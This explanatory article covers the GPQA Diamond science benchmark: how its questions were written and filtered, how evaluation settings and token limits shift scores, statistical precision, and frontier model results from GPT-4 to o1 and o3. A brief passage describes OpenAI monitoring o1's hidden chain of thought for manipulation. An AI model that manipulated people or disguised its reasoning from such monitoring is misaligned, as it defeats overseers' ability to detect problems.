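# GPQA Diamond scores of frontier AI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5

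## What GPQA Diamond asks and how a score is produced

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists wrote them to be hard even for clever people from other fields who can use a search engine, which is why the test's full name is Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. David Rein and seven co-authors released it in November 2023, and since early 2024 AI developers have reported a score on it with most of their major model releases. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 36 percent in late 2023. The strongest models of August 2025, including GPT-5, scored between 85 and 89 percent. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 96.3 percent, in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public ranking by a firm that runs the test itself.

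The meaning of such a percentage depends partly on how Rein's team picked the questions and partly on the small choices each evaluator makes when testing a model with them.

### Writing and checking the questions

Rein's team paid experts at PhD level to write questions in their own fields. Two other experts in the same field and three non-experts then tried to answer each question. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses the test, describes the non-experts as having PhDs in other sciences and unrestricted internet access. Rein recalls in a post on an NYU site that the non-experts spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question, partly out of interest and partly because the team offered large bonuses for correct answers.

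The test is so small mainly because writing and checking the questions was expensive. Rein puts the cost at about $120,000, not counting the lead author's salary. Experts earned nearly $100 an hour, and each question took roughly two hours of paid time. A rough breakdown is half an hour for writing, 15 minutes for each expert check and 20 minutes for each non-expert check, though the non-experts actually worked longer than that. The budget covered only one round of revision, after the first expert had tried the question.

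The team collected 546 questions in this way and published them as three nested sets: Extended (all 546), Main (448 after filtering) and Diamond (198). A question got into Diamond if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave this double filter as its reason for focusing on Diamond in *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), and other developers also focus on Diamond. Two experts can still agree on a wrong answer, and a few faulty answer keys start to matter once models score above 90 percent.

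### How well people do

Across all 546 questions, the experts checking them gave the writer's answer 65 percent of the time. Rein's team found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had explicitly described making a mistake. Counting those cases, about 9 percent of all answers, as agreement raises the rate to 74 percent. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, give both figures alongside 34 percent for non-experts and 25 percent for blind guessing among four options.

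Sources often misattribute the 65 and 34 percent figures to Diamond, as *USA* and Artificial Analysis both do. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports expert accuracy of 81.3 percent on Diamond alone.

Most of that rise comes from the selection rule. Rein's team threw out every question that both experts missed, so each remaining question had at least one right answer from the two experts, and expert accuracy on Diamond could not have come out below 50 percent whatever the experts knew. With two expert answers per question there are 396 answers, and 81.3 percent of 396 is 322. The remaining 74 would be wrong answers to 74 different questions, which leaves 124 questions that both experts got right.

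Experts whose answers weren't used to choose the questions would therefore probably score below 81 percent. OpenAI later gave Diamond to its own group of PhD experts, who scored about 70 percent, which is consistent with this.

The filter has the opposite effect on non-experts, lowering their accuracy. Most of the three non-experts got each Diamond question wrong, so at most one got it right, and non-expert accuracy on Diamond cannot exceed a third. The often-cited 34 percent is slightly above that limit, so it must come from the larger set.

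### What kind of question it is

Balachandran and colleagues count 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology, so a model could miss every biology question and still score 90 percent. Much of the chemistry is organic. *Theoria* (2026), a paper on checking informal reasoning, used a sample of 65 Diamond questions from 11 subfields, and 22 of those questions were in organic chemistry. *Infant Agent* (2024) names quantum mechanics, astrophysics and genetics among the other fields.

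Researchers try to keep the questions off the open web because text there tends to end up in training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does not reproduce or paraphrase any questions, and Epoch AI, a research group that tests most leading models, puts its logs behind a CAPTCHA.

A question generally describes a specific situation and asks for a result that takes several steps to reach, such as the product of a multi-step synthesis or a quantity that follows from a physical set-up. Recalling a fact is rarely enough. The four options can make some of the work unnecessary, however. One expert who checked a physics question remarked that a solver could skip the calculation and test which options met certain conditions. Models seem to do this rarely. Nordfors (2026), in *The Metanym Game*, gave Diamond to 12 models and found that in 99.5 percent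 of replies the model derived a solution and then picked the option that matched it.

### From question to score

The prompt for each evaluation contains a question, four options, and instructions for answering. The questions are fixed, but there is no standard set of instructions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used libraries of testing code. They differ in whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, in the answer format, and in the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is.

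| Library | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Answer format in the prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None specified | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | Last line gives the letter | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | No | Final answer as a letter | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | Last line gives the letter | 0.5 |

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and got average scores from 74 to 80 percent. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much. Older models were more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

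Evaluators usually shuffle the four options, because a model that tends to pick a particular letter could otherwise score higher or lower depending on how often that letter is correct. Anthropic reshuffled the options for every run of Claude 3. Nordfors shuffled them once and used the same order for all 12 models, which made the right answer A in 48 questions, B in 51, C in 47 and D in 52.

The model then writes its reply, which nearly always includes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps written before the answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before answering, can need many tokens (words or pieces of words) for these steps. According to Epoch AI, the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on Diamond.

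A short pattern-matching program then searches the reply for the answer letter. Liquid AI, a company that builds small models, has a test procedure called *GPQA Diamond* that removes the reasoning first, presumably so that a letter mentioned there does not count. A reply with no letter in the expected form gets no credit, even if its science is correct. In Epoch AI's tests, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15 percent and open-mistral-7b averaged 13 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they did not format their answers as the prompt asked.

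This affects better models less, but it can still change their scores. When Nordfors rescored the 12 models and accepted only an explicit final statement of the answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8 to 77.3 percent and GPT-4.1 mini from 63.1 to 60.1 percent. The scores of nine models did not change.

Finally, most evaluators repeat the whole test and average the scores. Epoch AI usually does 16 runs. Anthropic did 10 for Claude 3, after finding very high variance between single runs. The default is 4 runs for *GPQA* in Inspect Evals, a public library of test code.

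### Variants that change the number

The usual headline figure is pass@1, the accuracy when a model gives one answer per question. It belongs to a family of measures. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts solves the problem. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c of them are right, the estimate for that question is

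$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n. Three right answers in five attempts count as 0.6, and the score is the average over all 198 questions. So a pass@1 figure need not come from a single run: Liquid AI's comes from 990 answers, five to each question.

In majority voting, the evaluator samples many answers to each question and scores only the most common one. Papers label this Maj@32 or cons@64, where the number is how many answers were sampled. Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question, and zero-shot means giving none. In March 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4 percent zero-shot, 53.3 percent with five examples, and 59.5 percent with five examples and a majority vote among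 32 attempts. This nine-point range for one model is as large as many of the gaps between successive releases. The majority-vote scores also varied between runs, with some in the low 60s and others in the mid-50s, so Anthropic averaged ten of them.

Some research papers also report best-of-n, which credits the model if any of its n attempts is right. Nobody could use this method in practice without the answer key. Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's best-of-5 score came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average score, and took this as a sign that a model trained to pick out its own best answer could nearly catch up. That inference is shaky on a four-option test, because someone guessing at random five times would hit the right letter on 76 percent of questions (one minus 0.75 to the fifth power).

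Tool use means letting the model search the web or run code while it answers. *Infant Agent* treats both as part of the task, whereas Nordfors switched tools off. A model that can search the web may find the Diamond dataset itself or a site that has copied its questions, a risk Epoch AI raises for benchmarks in general.

Scores can also depend on reasoning effort, a setting on many recent models that controls how long they work before answering. Nordfors quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4, which scored 74.9 percent without extended thinking and 79.6 percent with it. Near the top of the scale, more effort may not raise the score. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent on its "Xhigh" setting and 96.1 percent on "Max", a difference of less than half a question.

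### A token limit in June 2026

The limit on reply length can matter more than any of these. In June 2026 Nordfors ran Diamond on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at temperature 0, with no tools, the separate reasoning channel disabled, and replies limited to 2,048 tokens. Google's two models wrote long derivations in their replies, and the limit cut many of them off before they reached an answer letter.

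The program could not read 103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 198 answers. Those counted as wrong, so the model's first score was 82 out of 198, or 41 percent. Of the 95 answers the program could read, 86 percent were right.

Nordfors then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and reran only the questions that had no readable answer. Thirteen still had none. The model got 78 of the other 90 right, which almost doubled its score to 160 out of 198, or 80.8 percent.

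Leaving out the unreadable answers would have taken less work than a second attempt, but it would have raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by nearly ten points. That model had 50 unreadable answers in the first pass because its replies were cut off. It was right on 82 percent of the replies it completed in that pass, but on only 59 percent of those it completed at the second attempt, probably because the questions that need long working are also harder. Its final score was 72.2 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out the unreadable answers would have given nearly the same score as the second attempt did.

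Nordfors published both passes, so readers can see what happened. Testers don't always do this, and the fault is common. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through different commercial hosting services and found that some services cut replies off below their advertised limits and others returned empty replies. A surprisingly low score from an outside tester may be due more to the connection than to the model.

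### How precise a score is

Suppose the set-up is sound. There is still the matter of luck, because 198 questions are only a sample of all the graduate-level science questions that experts might have written. If p is the share of right answers as a fraction, the standard error of one run, a measure of how far the score would typically stray by chance, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{198}}$$

For a score of 50 percent, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by the 198 questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0355, or about 3.6 percentage points. The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100 percent, because p(1 − p) gets smaller. Chance moves a score by less than two standard errors about 95 percent of the time, which gives the ranges in the last column.

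| Score | Standard error, one run | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 points | 43 to 57% |
| 85% | 2.5 points | 80 to 90% |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 92 to 98% |

Inspect Evals reports three single runs from December 2025 that illustrate the formula. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2 percent (standard error 3.4 points), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7 percent (3.2 points), and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9 percent (1.8 points).

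Averaging over several runs reduces only part of this error. Suppose two models both score 50 percent. The first always answers the same half of the questions correctly and misses the rest, so its score is the same on every run. Averaging leaves its error at the full 3.6 points, because its score could have been higher or lower on a different set of 198 questions. The second has an even chance of answering each question correctly, so its score varies between runs, and averaging 16 of them cuts the error by a factor of four, to 0.9 points.

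Real models are somewhere in between. Write $p_i$ for a model's chance of getting question i right, and K for the number of runs. The squared standard error of the average is then approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ across questions}}{198}+\frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{198\,K}$$

More runs shrink the second term but don't change the first. Epoch AI gives a standard error of 2.7 points for Mistral Large 2407, which scored 51.3 percent in Epoch's tests, compared with 3.6 points for a single run. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84.8 percent, it gives 2.6 points, no lower than the single-run formula gives. A strong model tends to get a given question right every time or wrong every time, so there may be little variation between runs for averaging to remove.

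When two models answer the same 198 questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so some of the luck cancels out when the scores are compared. A direct comparison under identical settings is therefore more precise than the table suggests. Developers' announcements rarely include such a comparison, because each company runs the test in its own way.

Averaging also does not remove errors that recur on every run, such as a wrong answer in the key, an extraction program that rejects a valid format, or questions that leaked into the training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have averaged close to 41 percent over sixteen runs of Nordfors's first test with the 2,048-token limit.

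## From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2023 to October 2024

Most charts of progress on GPQA Diamond start with GPT-4. "GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark" (Rein et al.), which introduced the questions, reports several scores for GPT-4 that vary with the prompt and the question set. In March 2024, Anthropic reprinted these scores next to the results for its new model, Claude 3 Opus. Both models wrote out a chain of thought in every case.

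| Question set | GPT-4, no worked examples | GPT-4, five worked examples | Claude 3 Opus, no worked examples | Claude 3 Opus, five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond (198 questions) | 35.7% | 38.8% | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Main (448) | 39.5% | 39.7% | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| Extended (546) | 38.1% | 38.7% | 48.8% | 49.2% |

The 35.7 percent is the lowest of GPT-4's six scores, and later comparisons mostly use it because developers usually report Diamond without worked examples. A GPT-4 score of 39 percent comes either from a test with worked examples or from one of the larger sets. On Diamond, worked examples raised GPT-4's score by about three points, or six questions.

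Rein's team also let GPT-4 search the web, which barely changed its accuracy. That fits how the team chose the questions, since most non-experts had answered them incorrectly even with a search engine. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 scored 28.1 percent on Diamond, three points better than guessing.

Rein's team tested gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Epoch AI later ran the same version with its own prompt and got 33 percent. In Epoch AI's tests, Anthropic's two models of 2023, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, scored 35 and 36 percent, about level with GPT-4 by this measure.

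OpenAI released a better model, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023, the same month the questions came out. Epoch AI's score for its first version is 43 percent, so the best available model was already some way above the usual starting point.

### Claude 3 Opus reaches 50 percent

Claude 3 Opus, the largest of three models that Anthropic announced in March 2024, scored 50.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, averaged over ten runs. Anthropic described this as a great improvement on earlier models but still somewhat below the accuracy of experts, which it put at 60 to 80 percent.

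The two smaller models in the family scored lower, with Claude 3 Sonnet at 40.4 percent and Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest, at 33.3 percent, a little below GPT-4.

Opus also gained the most from majority voting. Voting among 32 answers raised its five-example score by 6.2 points, to 59.5 percent, while Sonnet gained 3.4 points and Haiku 3.7. Voting helps when a model gives several different answers to a question and the most common one is right, but it hurts when the most common one is wrong. A stronger model probably has more questions where its most common answer is right but not its only one.

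Two outside tests support Opus's single-answer score. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, ran the model through Anthropic's service and got 49.7 percent with one prompt and 50.7 percent with another. Epoch AI got 48 percent.

Leaked questions are also unlikely to explain this rise. Anthropic's public web data for Claude 3 ended in August 2023, three months before Rein's team released the questions. The company also used private data, for which it gives no dates. Models trained on later web data could have seen the questions.

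### How far ahead of GPT-4 was it?

Opus beat GPT-4's published score by 14.7 points, but that score came from a nine-month-old model. In July 2024, AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan criticised the comparison in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* because Anthropic had used an outdated GPT-4 when GPT-4 Turbo was already available. Turbo did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores.

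Chan traces Anthropic's GPT-4 numbers to OpenAI's launch post of March 2023, but the GPQA numbers can't have come from there because GPQA didn't exist until that November. Anthropic took them from Rein's paper, and they are for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The objection that the numbers are for an outdated version still holds, because the June version was also out of date.

Anthropic could not have looked up a better number, because the Microsoft researchers who had tested GPT-4 Turbo on other benchmarks had not run GPQA. OpenAI published the missing scores, for three versions of Turbo, in the results table of *simple-evals*, its public testing library.

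| GPT-4 Turbo version | Score on Diamond | Lead of Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 42.5% | 7.9 points |
| January 2024 | 41.4% | 9.0 points |
| April 2024 | 49.3% | 1.1 points |

The first two versions of Turbo were the ones available when Opus came out, so a fair estimate of Opus's lead at launch is eight or nine points, a little over half of the advertised gap. OpenAI updated Turbo in April, about five weeks after the Claude 3 announcement, and its score rose by almost eight points, which reduced Opus's lead to two questions.

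Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, gives Turbo 48.0 percent, citing OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o. That figure would make Opus's lead 2.4 points. This comparison does not apply to March, because the version of Turbo that scored in the high 40s did not yet exist.

Epoch AI ran Opus and two of the older GPT-4 models with the same prompt and found a similar pattern. Opus scored 15 points higher than the June 2023 GPT-4 and 5 points higher than the first GPT-4 Turbo.

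Opus's lead over GPT-4 also depends on the question set. With no worked examples, Opus led by 14.7 points on Diamond and 9.6 on Main. Diamond is a subset of Main, so the scores on Main's other 250 questions can be calculated from the totals. GPT-4 got about 42.5 percent of them right and Opus about 48.1 percent, a lead of 5.6 points. With five worked examples, the lead on those questions was 7.3 points.

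Claude 3 compared best with GPT-4 on Diamond. Some of the contrast with the other question sets may be chance, given how few questions there are. The experts also disagreed more often about questions outside Diamond, which may contribute. If more of those questions have doubtful answer keys, a model that knows more science gets less credit for it.

### GPT-4o and its system prompt

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a Diamond score of 53.6 percent, 3.2 points above Opus. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) mainly promoted it as a single model for text, images and sound that was twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo at half the price. On text, reasoning and coding, the company claimed only "GPT‑4 Turbo-level performance".

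GPT-4o scored 53.6 percent with a ChatGPT system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the question. With a plainer prompt, "You are a helpful assistant," it scored 49.9 percent in OpenAI's own tests. That is half a point below Opus's published score and almost identical to the score of the April version of GPT-4 Turbo. Whether GPT-4o held the record in May 2024 therefore depends on the choice of a short system prompt unrelated to science.

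Why the prompt mattered so much is unclear. The same change moved the April GPT-4 Turbo's score by only 0.2 points, in the other direction, so the ChatGPT wording does not help in general. OpenAI sold successive versions of GPT-4o under that one name, and their scores also varied. The August 2024 version scored 53.1 percent with the plain prompt, while the November 2024 version dropped to 46.0 percent.

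Epoch AI reports a Diamond score of 49 percent for both the May and August versions of GPT-4o, one point higher than for Opus. The gap was much larger in its results for the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where GPT-4o scored 48 percent and Opus 34 percent. GPT-4o was clearly stronger at some kinds of reasoning, but this made little difference to its Diamond score.

Press coverage was less careful. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's new GPT-4o model beats Gemini and Claude to set new benchmarks* reprinted OpenAI's comparison table, but the GPQA entries for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro are blank, so the table does not show that GPT-4o beat Gemini on GPQA.

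### Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes the larger Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, five weeks after GPT-4o. It scored 59.4 percent on Diamond with no worked examples, 5.8 points above GPT-4o's best figure and 9.0 points above Opus.

This record was more convincing than the previous one because the new model's lead stayed almost the same with a different tester and prompt. In its own tests, Epoch AI scored the model at 56 percent, 7 points above GPT-4o and 8 points above Opus.

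"Sonnet" is Anthropic's label for a mid-priced model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was faster and cheaper to use than Claude 3 Opus. It scored 19 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Claude 3 Sonnet, which had come out less than four months earlier.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.2 percent with five examples and a majority vote over 32 answers, 7.8 points more than with one answer and no examples. Anthropic gives no single-answer score with five examples for this model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the voting and how much from the examples. Its June score of 59.4 percent with one answer and no examples was almost the same as the 59.5 percent Opus reached in March with both five examples and voting.

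Other developers were now not far behind. xAI's Grok 2 scored 56.0 percent that August, according to the figure OpenAI lists, and Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B scored about 51 percent.

### Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October Claude

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved by 13 percentage points in Epoch AI's tests without a change in version number. Epoch measured 45 percent for a first version, which it dates to February 2024, and 58 percent for the version Google released on 24 September. Anthropic's comparison table from October lists 59.1 percent as Google's own figure for the September version.

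A gain that large is unlikely to be noise, and the mathematics results support it. Epoch AI scored the two versions at 36 and 67 percent on the hardest level of MATH. Over the same months, Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 41 to 49 percent on Diamond, which put a cheap model level with GPT-4o and Opus in Epoch's tests.

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 without changing the name. Anthropic reported 65.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, 5.6 percentage points more than the June version.

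OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September, and it scored higher than the upgraded Sonnet, at above 70 percent. Anthropic therefore claimed state-of-the-art results for Sonnet only "among its model class". Sonnet's score was within the 60 to 80 percent range that Anthropic had earlier given for experts, but below the roughly 70 percent that OpenAI measured for its own group of PhDs.

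The October gain is less certain than the June one. Epoch AI's score rose only from 56 to 58 percent, while the published score rose 5.6 points. The table below compares the published scores for the period with Epoch's. The published GPT-4 score is from Rein's team, and the others are from the developers.

| Model | Released | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | 35.7% | 33% |
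| GPT-4 Turbo, first version | November 2023 | 42.5% | 43% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 50.4% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53.6% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 59.4% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | September 2024 | 59.1% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 65.0% | 58% |

Epoch's scores are lower than the developers' for every model except GPT-4 Turbo, and the largest difference, 7 points, is for the upgraded Sonnet. Epoch lists standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.4 points for these models, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but chance alone would not usually make six of the seven scores lower. A likely reason is that each developer knows which prompt and settings suit its own model, whereas Epoch uses a common prompt. GPT-4o's results with two system prompts show how much the prompt can affect a score.

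In autumn 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second Gemini 1.5 Pro were tied in Epoch's measurements, but Sonnet was six points ahead in the scores their developers reported.

### What the developers said about the causes

None of the three companies explained why its Diamond score rose, and they described their training only in general terms.

Anthropic gave the most detail about training. It trained Claude 3 on public web pages, private data from other companies, data from paid contractors, and data it generated itself, and it removed duplicates and filtered the text. The model first learned to predict words, then went through post-training, in which a developer shapes how a model responds. This included human feedback and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Anthropic says this stage was meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless.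 It does not mention science questions, and it does not disclose the number of parameters, the quantity of text or the amount of computation used.

In describing GPT-4o, OpenAI mentioned two years of work on efficiency "at every layer of the stack". OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) adds that a single neural network, trained on text, images and sound together, handles all three. This explains the fast voice replies, but it is not an obvious reason for a better score in organic chemistry.

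Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nine points higher than Opus on Diamond with less than a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation. Anthropic had promised to run its full set of danger tests on any model that used four times more effective compute than the last one to go through them, which was Opus. The company stated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach this threshold.

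Anthropic also wrote that the model's better results on tests of dangerous abilities were in line with "incremental training and elicitation techniques". Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has. The company used similar language about the October upgrade's results on such tests. The same techniques may well have raised the Diamond score too.

The scores give some indirect evidence about the effect of scale. Within the Claude 3 family, scores rise with the number of parameters, from 33 percent for Haiku to 40 percent for Sonnet and 50 percent for Opus. The three models were released together and had the same training data cutoff, so size probably explains a large part of the difference.

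Size explains much less of the gains from one generation to the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V2, a downloadable model released in May 2024, was trained with about a twentieth of the central estimate and scored 42 percent in Epoch's tests, 9 percentage points more than GPT-4. Its developers must have gained a good deal from something other than computation, such as better data, a better design or better post-training.

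The causes of the record scores can't be separated any further, because Epoch gives no training compute figures for the models that set them. Its entries are blank for GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The entry for GPT-4o is "Not known", with a remark that the model is more capable than GPT-4.

### How fast scores were rising

Published scores rose from 35.7 percent in November 2023 to 65.0 percent in October 2024, or 29 points in eleven months. The first score is for GPT-4, which was no longer OpenAI's best model. Measured from GPT-4 Turbo, the rise is 22.5 points. With Epoch AI's results at both ends, 43 and 58 percent, it is 15 points, or between one and one and a half points a month, about half the pace of the published scores.

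Observers at the time noticed that progress was accelerating, though they mostly looked at measures other than GPQA Diamond. *Accolades for OpenAI's GPT-4o Are Rising*, a Synthedia newsletter article from May 2024, said that every developer had spent more than a year trying to catch up with GPT-4, and that progress had been faster since late 2023. It concluded that only GPT-4o had really surpassed GPT-4. GPQA Diamond scores do not support that conclusion, since Claude 3 Opus had already outscored every available version of GPT-4 in March 2024.

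Chan was more sceptical about using such scores to rank models at all. Chan thought that a large gap between two models is good evidence that one is better, but that differences in method can easily outweigh a small gap. By this standard, the June 2024 record is good evidence of a better model, but GPT-4o's record in May is not. From personal use, Chan judged Opus slightly better than any GPT-4 model available at its release.

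Diamond drew attention partly because older tests had stopped separating the leading models. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent at its launch, Opus scored 86.8 percent, and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7 percent. In its yearly review of AI, covering 2024, the research institute Stanford HAI named MMLU among the tests that models had saturated. It found that this saturation, together with the improvement on newer tests such as GPQA, had led researchers to look for further ways to evaluate models.

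Cheap models also improved. In October 2024 Anthropic compared its new small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with small models from OpenAI and Google, and all three scored above GPT-4's original 35.7 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 40.2 percent, Claude 3.5 Haiku 41.6 percent, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 51.0 percent, which was higher than the score that had put Opus in the lead in March.

In Anthropic's own tests, its models still did badly on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students that requires long calculations and is not multiple-choice. Opus solved 7.9 percent of the problems, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.6 percent, and the October version 16.0 percent. Taking a majority vote among 64 answers raised the October version's score to only 27.6 percent.

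## OpenAI's o1 and o3 previews, September to December 2024

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. In the company's own tests, o1 answered 77 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, compared with about half for GPT-4o. An early version called o1-preview, which paying ChatGPT users could try immediately, scored 73 percent. The highest single-answer score any developer had previously published was 59.4 percent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

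On 20 December OpenAI announced a score of 87.7 percent for o3, the next model in the series. OpenAI did not release o3 to the public until April 2025, and the released version scored 83.3 percent.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had also written out a chain of thought when they took the test, but o1's training was new. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes using large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model's chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a procedure scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one was not working.

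These habits help with questions that take several steps. A sign error early in a physics derivation invalidates the steps that depend on it, but a model that rechecks its work may find and correct the error.

OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, the computation spent on answering. It plotted both trends for AIME, the high-school mathematics exam, with compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains required multiplying the compute. OpenAI published no such plot for Diamond, but it ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute setting unless it stated otherwise.

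OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the amount of computation behind either plot, the problems it trained the model on, or how it scored the model's attempts. Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's research lead, said in an interview that o1 was trained with a completely new optimisation algorithm and a dataset made for it, but he described neither. Outsiders had no detailed published account of this kind of training until the Chinese developer DeepSeek released one in January 2025.

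OpenAI's system card for o1 describes the data used in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The public sources include scientific literature and "reasoning data", and the private ones include paywalled content and specialised archives. Some of o1's improvement in science could therefore have come from training on more scientific text, though OpenAI did not compare this data with GPT-4o's.

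OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought from users, who saw a summary written by the model. The company wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for problems such as manipulation. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the reasoning to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users reasoning without such training. It also cited competitive advantage. Outsiders could read o1's reasoning only in a few examples in the launch post, which makes it harder to tell what had improved.

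### Where the figure of 78 percent comes from

OpenAI reported both a pass@1 score and a majority vote among 64 answers for each model.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer (pass@1) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Majority vote of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

Press reports usually gave o1's score as 78 percent, the majority-vote figure. A Nature article excerpted by Human Progress did this, and in the same sentence gave o1's physics score as 93 percent, the single-answer figure.

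Voting added only 0.7 points to o1's score, or between one and two questions, but added 5.5 points to GPT-4o's. o1's lead over GPT-4o is 26.7 points on single answers and 21.9 points with voting.

The small gain for o1 suggests that it usually gave the same answer to a question each time, right or wrong, so voting could correct few errors. A long chain of thought may already provide some of the benefit of voting, because the model can compare different approaches before answering.

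OpenAI's table is probably wrong to show o1-preview, the weaker model, slightly ahead of o1 on majority vote. The company also published majority-vote scores by subject, which convert exactly into whole numbers of questions. For o1-preview, they give 14 correct answers in biology, 56 in chemistry and 77 in physics, a total of 147 out of 198, or 74.2 percent. For o1, they give 13, 61 and 81, a total of 155, or 78.3 percent, which is the score the table lists for o1-preview. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 111 out of 198, which matches its published 56.1 percent.

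If 74.2 percent is right, voting raised o1-preview's score by about one point, similar to its effect on o1's. OpenAI still repeated the 78.3 percent figure in December, on the chart it used to introduce o3.

### Scores by subject

Multiplying the number of questions in each subject by the single-answer scores shows where the extra right answers came from.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Extra right answers, GPT-4o to o1 |
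|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | about 29 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | about 23 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | about 1 |
| All | 198 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | about 53 |

Nearly all of the 53 extra right answers were in physics and chemistry. Physics improved most: GPT-4o missed about 35 questions and o1 about 6, more than four-fifths fewer. Chemistry errors fell by two-fifths, from about 56 to 33. Almost three-quarters of the roughly 45 questions o1 still got wrong were in chemistry.

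The biology scores are too imprecise to show whether reasoning training helps in that subject. With only 19 questions, each is worth more than five points, and the standard error of a single run is about 11 points. The rise from 61.6 to 69.2 percent amounts to 1.4 questions. By majority vote, GPT-4o got 12 right, o1-preview 14 and o1 13. These results are about as consistent with no improvement as with a sizeable one.

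### Calculation and recall

The subject scores suggest that o1 improved mainly at reasoning. Physics questions tend to need long calculations from principles that appear many times in any large model's training data. Organic chemistry questions also take several steps, but each step can depend on knowing how a particular reagent behaves, and longer reasoning won't supply a fact the model never learned.

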